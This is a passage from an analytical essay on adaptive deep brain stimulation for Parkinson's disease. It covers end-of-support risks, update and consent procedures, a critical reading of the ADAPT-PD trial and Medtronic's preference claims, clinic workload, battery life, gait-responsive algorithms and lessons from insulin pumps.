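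One of them, Ross Doerr, learned in early 2020 that he could get a software upgrade. After hearing rumors about the company, he called his therapist there, who told him that the staff had just lost their jobs and that he wouldn't be getting the upgrade.

Second Sight's implants kept working as long as the glasses and processing units did, but a user whose unit broke could lose their artificial vision because the company no longer made replacements.

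A DBS implant would fail differently, because it has its own battery and runs its own algorithm. The invented patient's stimulation would continue after her manufacturer closed, using the thresholds set at her last clinic visit. Those thresholds could become unsuitable within days if her beta power drifted, as it did in some of the Berlin patients. Her clinic could adjust them only while its tablet, app and login still worked. If her patient programmer broke, she couldn't pause the algorithm. After about six years, she would need a new neurostimulator that fitted her existing leads.

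Manufacturers can prepare for the end of support while they still have money and staff. They could deposit the programming software, security keys and repair instructions with an independent body, which would release them to clinics if support ended. They could also set aside spare patient programmers and make sure that no implant needs authorization from a company server to keep running. The deposit is only a partial solution, because somebody has to maintain the software and the stored keys would attract thieves.

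A company can also stop supporting a single algorithm while staying in business. Patients should then get enough warning to test continuous stimulation with their clinician before support ends. If nobody will be able to adjust the algorithm's thresholds afterward, switching to a tested, fixed level of stimulation is usually safer than leaving the algorithm running.

### An update procedure

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented patient's implant offers a new version of its algorithm. The new version has a learned filter that removes walking artifacts. It can also raise the stimulation rate from 125 to 145 pulses per second when the amplitude is already at its upper limit.

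The user and her clinic get 30 days' notice of a change to the algorithm. Security fixes come separately and sooner, because 30 days is too long to leave a flaw unfixed if it lets a stranger raise her stimulation. Such a fix can install the next time her implant connects, as long as it changes nothing else and the app shows her what the fix changed.

The notice includes a summary of what the algorithm will be allowed to do:

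| | Now | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm can change | Amplitude | Amplitude and pulse rate |
| Amplitude limits | 1.8–3.2 mA | 1.8–3.2 mA |
| Pulse rate | 125 per second | 125–145 per second |
| Highest energy it can deliver | Today's maximum | 16% above today's maximum |
| How long a pause lasts | Until you end it | Until you end it |
| Data that leave the implant | Only when you connect | Only when you connect |

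The algorithm could deliver more energy than before even if its amplitude limit stayed the same, because energy rises in proportion to the pulse rate. A notice that said "your stimulation limits have not changed" would then be true only of the amplitude, so the notice has to cover the whole dose.

Her clinician asks for consent to the filter and the rate change separately, so that she can get a fix for her walking artifact without giving the algorithm more authority. The manufacturer then has more testing to do, because each optional part doubles the number of versions. Offering just two versions, one with the extra authority and one without, would keep the testing manageable.

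She also has to be able to refuse an update and keep her treatment. The manufacturer could support the old version at least until her next battery replacement, when she and her clinician will review the whole system anyway. If the old version turns out to be unsafe, her clinician can offer continuous stimulation instead.

She accepts the filter, refuses the rate change and starts a trial. In ADAPT-PD, participants who tolerated both adaptive modes used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was which. Her clinic tests the old and new versions the same way. She keeps a diary, and the log records her pauses and the hours at each limit. The 60-day trial may show whether the new version suits her, but one patient's trial can't reveal a fault that affects one person in a thousand. The manufacturer has to look for such faults across all its users.

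At the end of the trial, the implant returns to the old version unless she and her clinician both choose the new one. It stores both versions with their settings, so the clinic can switch between them without contacting the manufacturer. The clinic tests the switch before the trial starts. If the hardware allows it, the clinic holds stimulation at 2.6 mA while the software changes. If something goes wrong at night, she can pause the algorithm and call in the morning.

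A manufacturer could put this whole procedure into its change control plan. StarFish Medical describes a part of the plan that covers how updates reach users, what the company tells them and how it monitors the results, but doesn't list user consent or a way to undo an update. If a manufacturer added both and FDA authorized the plan, skipping either would be a deviation from it, and FDA could act on that.

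## Clinical and commercial pressure to give algorithms more authority

The update procedure in the last example takes two months of a clinic's attention and leaves the manufacturer with an extra version to test. Both have reasons to want a quicker procedure. Clinics are short of programming time, manufacturers compete for patients, and some new forms of stimulation change faster than anyone could press a button. A better reason to give algorithms more authority is that they may treat people better than a fixed setting does.

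### What ADAPT-PD measured

Most of the evidence for that better reason comes from the ADAPT-PD trial. Its main report, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), covers 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. The team evaluated 40 in dual threshold mode and 35 in single threshold mode, and 30 used both. Another 17 people with a different electrode setup were in a separate group.

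The trial's goal for each mode was for at least half of the participants to keep their good "on" time, meaning time without troublesome dyskinesia, within a fixed margin of what they had on continuous stimulation. 91% of participants did so in dual threshold mode and 79% in single threshold mode.

FDA also reports what happens when the people left out of the main analysis, because they found a mode unacceptable during setup, count as failures:

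| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 68 | 68 |
| Began setup | 52 | 52 |
| Clinicians got the mode working | 43 | 46 |
| Found the mode acceptable and entered the main analysis | 35 | 40 |
| Met the goal | 79% | 91% |
| Met the goal, with "unacceptable" counted as failure | 64% | 79% |

The last row is more useful to a patient deciding whether to try the algorithm, who doesn't yet know which group they will end up in. For single threshold mode, the lower confidence limit on the 64% is 46%, so the share of people trying this mode who would meet the goal could be less than half.

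### A goal that was easy to meet

The allowance for lost good "on" time changed after the trial. Under the original plan, a participant could lose up to one standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary between people) and still count as a success. FDA reviewers objected that this tied the allowance to the trial's own data, so the more the results varied, the more time a participant could lose. With lopsided results, as in single threshold mode, the risk of a false positive was too high.

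The new allowance was stricter, at a flat two hours a day. *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, an earlier conference abstract by Bronte-Stewart, reported success rates of 95% for dual threshold mode and 92% for single threshold mode, presumably under the original rule. Koeglsperger and colleagues also attribute the final rates of 91% and 79% to the original rule, but FDA's summary and the trial report both give them for the two-hour rule. The change counts in the trial's favor because it made the results look worse.

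Two hours is still a large loss, since the FDA treats a change of one hour as clinically significant. A participant who lost an hour and fifty minutes of good time a day counted as a success.

A rough calculation shows that the standard was easy to meet. Bronte-Stewart's abstract reports that the change in "on" time had a standard deviation of 3.6 hours in single threshold mode and 3.0 in dual threshold mode. If the algorithm made no difference on average and the changes were normally distributed with these standard deviations, about 71% of participants in single threshold mode and 75% in dual threshold mode would still have lost less than two hours. The observed 79% in single threshold mode is not far above that, though the 91% in dual threshold mode is more convincing.

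The hours themselves are better evidence than the pass rates. The gains averaged 1.3 hours a day in dual threshold mode and 0.6 in single threshold mode, but these averages don't show how many people did worse. In single threshold mode, 13 people did better than on continuous stimulation and 16 did worse, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues. In dual threshold mode, 22 did better and 13 did worse.

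The trial was also open-label, meaning participants knew when they were on adaptive stimulation, and everyone had continuous stimulation first. Anything else that changed over those months, including participants' hopes for the new treatment, could therefore have affected the diaries. Participants wore a movement-tracking watch, but its scores didn't correlate with the trial's other measures, so they can't resolve this uncertainty. Average quality-of-life scores hardly changed.

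### Where the 98% figure comes from

Medtronic's May 2026 brochure *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* has a large "98%" above the claim that patients preferred adaptive stimulation to traditional DBS after 30 days. According to a footnote, the figure is based on 45 patients.

Those 45 people had already completed setup and found at least one mode acceptable. At the end of the evaluation phase, they could stay on adaptive stimulation or go back to continuous stimulation and leave the trial. Of the 45, 44 stayed. Someone with no strong view had good reason to stay, because leaving meant giving up a feature not yet sold in the countries where the trial ran.

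The trial also asked participants directly which treatment they preferred, and the answers were less one-sided:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stayed on adaptive stimulation after the evaluation phase | 44 of 45 (98%) |
| Preferred dual threshold mode to their earlier continuous stimulation | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Preferred single threshold mode to their earlier continuous stimulation | 22 of 33 (67%) |
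| Stayed, as a share of everyone who began setup | 44 of 52 (85%) |
| Stayed, as a share of everyone enrolled | 44 of 68 (65%) |

When asked directly, 10% of patients preferred continuous stimulation to dual threshold mode and 21% preferred it to single threshold mode. The rest had no preference. The last two rows include people who never got to try the algorithm, so they measure how many patients it reached rather than how well they liked it.

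Four participants across both groups in the trial later changed their minds and left after the evaluation phase because they preferred continuous stimulation. Doctors withdrew two more, one because the algorithm wasn't controlling symptoms well enough and one after a fall, when it was unclear that adaptive stimulation was helping.

It would be accurate to say that 98% chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. About 70% is a better estimate of how many people preferred it, still a clear majority. The same brochure lists the trial's limitations, including that Medtronic "cannot conclude superiority" of adaptive over continuous stimulation.

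### The patient's case for automation

A clear majority is a good reason to take the benefit seriously. In dual threshold mode, "off" time fell by 1.6 hours a day, which gave a person about 11 more hours a week of freer movement. These people were already doing well on continuous stimulation, so they had less room to improve than someone with severe swings between "on" and "off". Koeglsperger and colleagues note that DBS surgery itself typically adds three to five hours a day, and that reprogramming continuous stimulation seems to add about as much as the algorithm did. An extra hour a day is worth having on top of a working treatment, and anyone who already has a Percept can get it without a new operation.

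Many participants also valued benefits that the diary didn't measure. Of those who continued in the long-term phase, 66% reported smaller fluctuations in their symptoms, 63% better movement and 45% fewer side effects. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that people who chose an adaptive mode despite having fewer hours of good "on" time may have found their days more predictable, or felt more confident and in control. After about a year, 30 of the 38 people who answered a satisfaction survey said they would definitely recommend adaptive stimulation.

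Handing a task to an algorithm can leave a person feeling more in control. Someone who has to use a handset every time a pill wears off spends part of the day managing the disease, and can't do it while asleep. Delegating that job is a legitimate use of the user's authority, as was Stecher's return to continuous stimulation. A safeguard that makes the algorithm too much trouble to use would deprive people who want it of hours of good symptom control.

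But these benefits came from an algorithm with little authority. The upper and lower stimulation limits were on average 0.8 mA apart in single threshold mode and 0.9 mA apart in dual threshold mode. Clinicians set both limits, and patients could pause. Koeglsperger and colleagues write that clinicians often favor dual threshold mode partly because, with a narrow range, it behaves much like continuous stimulation. ADAPT-PD is therefore evidence for letting an algorithm adjust amplitude inside a small, tested window, but not for widening the window or letting the algorithm control more of the dose.

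### Less adjusting at home, more work in the clinic

When it announced FDA approval, Medtronic (2025) promised a system that would adjust itself, "minimizing the need for patients to manually adjust stimulation". It may well do that for patients, but the evidence suggests that clinics have more adjusting to do, at least at first.

In ADAPT-PD, setup took one or two days in the clinic, followed by up to 60 days of adjustments. The FDA counted 183 visits at which clinicians reprogrammed a device because of a stimulation-related problem. Three took place before the algorithm was turned on, 77 during setup and adjustment, and the rest in later phases. Pausing the algorithm was useful while the settings were still wrong. Clinicians or patients did so in connection with 48 of the 77 setup and adjustment visits, involving 25 people. The number fell to 10 visits in the evaluation phase.

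The trial's participants already had good continuous settings, which a new patient would also need several visits to find. A fair comparison would start one group of new patients on each treatment and count the hours spent on programming. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that no large trial has compared time or cost. They think adaptive stimulation could eventually save programming time if the control signal is stable and the clinician picks a suitable algorithm.

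For now, the review describes an additional calibration phase, which should begin no earlier than a month after surgery because the operation itself can temporarily suppress beta activity. After that, the thresholds need periodic review. The clinician's job moves from adjusting the dose to checking that the signal still means what it did. The eight-patient study by Busch and colleagues is consistent with this. The review led to a published exchange in the same journal, including a reply by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), *Authors' Comments on 'Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease'*.

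Medtronic's brochure says ordinary care will take less time and fewer visits than the trial protocol, because clinics can use recordings made at home from the start. It also says setup requires no off-medication visits beyond the first standard programming visit.

Using home recordings from the start is sensible, and Busch and colleagues did the same. Dropping the off-medication visits is riskier, because a lower limit set while medication is working can be too low at other times, as it was in half of the Berlin patients. A clinic can avoid this by testing the lower limit at the first standard visit, when the patient is off medication anyway, and writing down the result for later. Otherwise, the lighter workflow saves an hour but omits one of the few tests that protect patients from a badly tuned algorithm.

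Whether the algorithm saves the clinic time overall depends on how much follow-up it needs. Suppose setup takes three extra visits of an hour each, and the algorithm then saves one 45-minute visit a year. The clinic recovers the setup time after four years. If beta power drifts and the clinic has to add even one threshold check a year, it never recovers that time.

Medtronic is also automating parts of setup. The same FDA approval covered a tool that uses brain signals to help the clinician choose which electrode contact to stimulate. Medtronic, citing a conference abstract, says the tool makes initial selection 85% faster. A clinician can check the suggestion by testing the contact on the patient, but many will be tempted to skip the test when the clinic is busy. The choice of contact matters a great deal. The man who became ecstatic did so after clinicians added a lower contact.

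### Payment and liability

In the United States, the standard billing codes for DBS programming pay by the quarter hour of face-to-face time. Under these codes, clinics are paid for resetting thresholds with the patient in the room but not for reading stimulation logs between visits. This suits continuous stimulation better than adaptive stimulation, which needs more supervision between appointments. It also gives clinics a reason to welcome software that reads the logs for them. It is hard to judge how strongly payment affects their choices, and Koeglsperger and colleagues found no formal cost-effectiveness analysis of adaptive DBS.

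Liability could make clinicians more or less willing to give algorithms authority. If the clinical team stays as responsible as before, as Marks and colleagues hold, a clinician answers for thousands of changes that nobody watched. She might therefore be cautious about turning the algorithm on, or she might be glad to accept thresholds that the manufacturer's software suggests, because she could point to them if something went wrong.

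In finding the adaptive feature acceptably safe and effective, the FDA cited as an important consideration that patients "will always have the ability to pause" it and return to continuous stimulation. This gives manufacturers a reason not to weaken the pause later, since doing so would remove part of the case for approval. The FDA also wants clinics to offer prompt unscheduled visits, because more than half of the participants had stimulation-related problems during setup.

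### Battery life and competition

Battery life is a weaker reason for automation than it sounds. An analysis of 19 small studies, cited by Koeglsperger and colleagues, found that adaptive stimulation used about 55% less stimulation energy. But in ADAPT-PD, single threshold mode delivered only 15% less energy than continuous stimulation. The FDA reports a 13% drop for dual threshold mode and considers neither reduction clinically significant.

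Delivered energy is also only part of what drains a battery, because the implant has to read and process the brain signal too:

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Change in energy delivered | −15% | −13% |
| Median change in battery life per year | −4% | +5% |
| Range from the 20th to the 80th percentile of patients | −10% to −1% | 0% to +12% |
| Signal readings per second | 20 | 5 |

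The mode that cut delivered energy by the larger percentage shortened battery life, partly because it reads the signal four times as often. An algorithm that analyzed more of the signal, for example to recognize walking artifacts, would probably use more energy. Concern about battery life may therefore discourage some safeguards, such as better artifact detection and detailed logs, at least in implants that patients can't recharge.

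Competitive pressure is harder to measure. In the 2025 announcement, the head of Medtronic's neuroscience business called Medtronic the only company in the world to offer an adaptive DBS system that adjusts therapy in real time. Koeglsperger and colleagues list three other makers whose systems are extending adaptive stimulation: Newronica in Milan, PINS Medical in Beijing and Amber Therapeutics in Britain. Once several products adapt, manufacturers will need another selling point, and an obvious one is that patients never have to think about the device. Patients who want more say could push manufacturers to offer more control, but only if they can compare the controls before surgery, since they won't replace a brain implant just to get a better app.

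### Stimulation that follows each step

Two studies that appeared on the same day in June 2026 tested ways to improve walking, which continuous stimulation often fails to help. Their algorithms have to act at different speeds, which changes what a user can control.

In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) changed stimulation according to what the person was doing. In recordings from 35 people, signals from the subthalamic nucleus differed between sitting, standing and walking, although medication and stimulation reduced the differences. A decoder used these signals to switch to settings suited to each activity, and the team tested this in four people.

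Patients can make this kind of change by hand. In *Making DBS Respond to Everyday Movement*, an episode of the podcast Stimulating Brains, Eduardo Moraud, one of the study's senior researchers, describes a patient who already turned his stimulation up before walking because he felt it helped him walk better. Other participants needed less stimulation for walking, so an algorithm can't make the same change for everyone. The tests so far have been brief and supervised. A product could switch between presets automatically and still let the patient pick one, because an activity usually lasts long enough for a person to notice a wrong choice and correct it.

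*Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* describes an algorithm that changed the stimulation amplitude within every step, which left the patient no chance to intervene before each change. When the leg on the opposite side of the body swung forward, the implant raised stimulation from half of the patient's usual amplitude to the full amount, then lowered it again. Each ramp took 100 to 500 milliseconds.

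At 100 steps a minute, each leg swings 50 times. The implant on each side raises and lowers its output once per swing, so a person with two implants gets 200 changes a minute. To approve each change, the user would have to press a button more than three times a second while trying not to fall, and the next step would begin before they noticed a mistake.

The benefits are still uncertain. Three of the five participants compared the settings at home, for 8 to 10 days each, without knowing which was active. They reported fewer falls with this version than with continuous stimulation, but one of them never fell under any setting, so the reduction comes from the other two. Freezing episodes didn't become less frequent overall, and stiffness ratings were worse. The team also tried the opposite rule, lowering stimulation during the swing. This didn't significantly reduce falls, but it lengthened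 strides by 4.7%, compared with 0.9% under the original rule, which raises the question of whether the exact timing is what helps.

The detector made mistakes too. On average, it beat chance by 18.6%, with chance defined as the share of the walking cycle that a leg spends swinging. If those are percentage points and the leg swings for about 40% of the cycle, the detector was right a little under 60% of the time, about the same as an implant that never reacted.

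With stimulation this fast, three safeguards remain, and each needs some redesign.

The study chose its amplitude range well. The highest amplitude was the patient's own continuous setting, so a detection error could never deliver more than they already tolerated. The danger is at the low end of the range. If the invented patient used this system with a usual amplitude of 2.6 mA, its lower level would be 1.3 mA, which delivers a quarter of the energy. Her clinician should check that she can stand and turn safely at that level, in case the detector gets stuck there. Turning should be tested separately because the detector was less consistent on turns.

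The pause should take her to the full 2.6 mA, the setting she knows. She also has to be able to use it without stopping to find a handset, for example with a button on her wrist or a short voice command, because she can't hold a communicator to her chest if she feels her legs not working properly in the middle of a road.

**Review.** Half an hour of walking produces 6,000 changes in stimulation. At 16 bytes each, a full record takes up 96 kilobytes, so the implant could store one walk a day in detail and only counts for the rest. A person would learn little from the raw list. An ankle sensor, which participants in the study already wore, could show when each leg actually swung. The app could then report falls and how often stimulation had matched the step, and alert the clinic if the match got worse.

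Adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) also takes more clinic work. The team needed 4 to 10 sessions to tune each person's adaptive settings, after months of ordinary DBS programming.

### What happened with insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes went through a similar change earlier. An artificial pancreas, which Marks and colleagues mention as a counterpart to adaptive stimulation, combines a continuous glucose monitor with an insulin pump. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, adjusted background insulin by itself, but users still had to enter their meals.

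Some users went back to manual mode. They had been promised less work, but the system added to it, and they often complained about the finger-prick tests that calibrated the sensor, the number of alarms, and the time it took to make the system work.

Some of that work came from safeguards. The 670G sent users back to manual mode when its readings were no longer reliable enough, which is what a fallback mode should do. But when the fallback starts several times a week, with an alarm at three in the morning, people learn to leave the automation off. The same could happen with a DBS implant that alerted its user every time an artifact crossed a threshold.

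Later products reduced the interruptions and gave users more choice. The 670G aimed for a fixed glucose level of 120 mg/dL, with a temporary option of 150 for exercise. Its successor, the 780G, lets users and their clinicians choose 100, 110 or 120. Insulet's Omnipod 5 offers targets from 110 to 150. Automation and user settings increased together, an encouraging sign that one need not replace the other.

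The comparison is limited because a person with DBS has no independent way to measure beta power, and a target in the device's units would mean nothing to most people. A person with diabetes can prick a finger to check the glucose reading the algorithm is acting on, and doctors use the same measure to judge the treatment. Adjustable stimulation limits are a closer match to the insulin target than adjustable thresholds are.

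### What companies want to automate next

Marks and colleagues, who include employees of Medtronic and of the spinal stimulator maker Saluda Medical, call the move toward "fully autonomous adaptive therapies leveraging predictive AI" a critical frontier. Such a system would forecast symptoms and act before the patient felt any. The patient would then find it even harder to judge whether an intervention was needed, because they would feel no symptoms afterward whether or not it was.

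Makers of decoders have gone further with learned models. Synchron announced in March 2025 that it was developing Chiral, a large AI model trained on brain recordings, with the chipmaker Nvidia. Medtronic's 2025 announcement, by contrast, presents its adaptive feature as brain-computer interface technology and doesn't mention AI, which is accurate because the feature is a threshold rule. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review from November 2026, warns against treating every closed-loop device as AI and reports that reinforcement learning for DBS is still mostly limited to simulations and preclinical work. It calls for trials that compare automated methods with expert programming and measure side effects, programming time and workload as well as symptoms.

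Automated tuning will probably come before a fully learned controller. Koeglsperger and colleagues place it among the field's medium-term aims and AI-driven control among the longer-term ones. Automated tuning would also relieve the most pressing shortage, because finding thresholds takes up clinic time. The algorithm on today's Percept can't set any of its own rules. Letting a tuner set the thresholds would transfer more authority than it sounds, because whoever sets them decides how the patient's stimulation varies between its two limits during the day.

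Suppose a tuner recalculates the hypothetical patient's thresholds every Sunday from the past week's recordings. If her stimulation was stuck at 1.8 mA because the upper threshold was too high, the tuner could lower it within days, without an appointment. But if she spent the week on a walking holiday, movement artifacts would inflate the recordings and the tuner would raise both thresholds. When she returned to her desk on Monday, she would get too little stimulation.

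A designer could keep most of the benefit by letting the tuner move each threshold by no more than a tenth a week and preventing it from changing the stimulation limits. The app would show her the change on Sunday evening, with a button that restores last week's thresholds. Her clinic would also see the change and get an alert if she pressed the button two weeks in a row.
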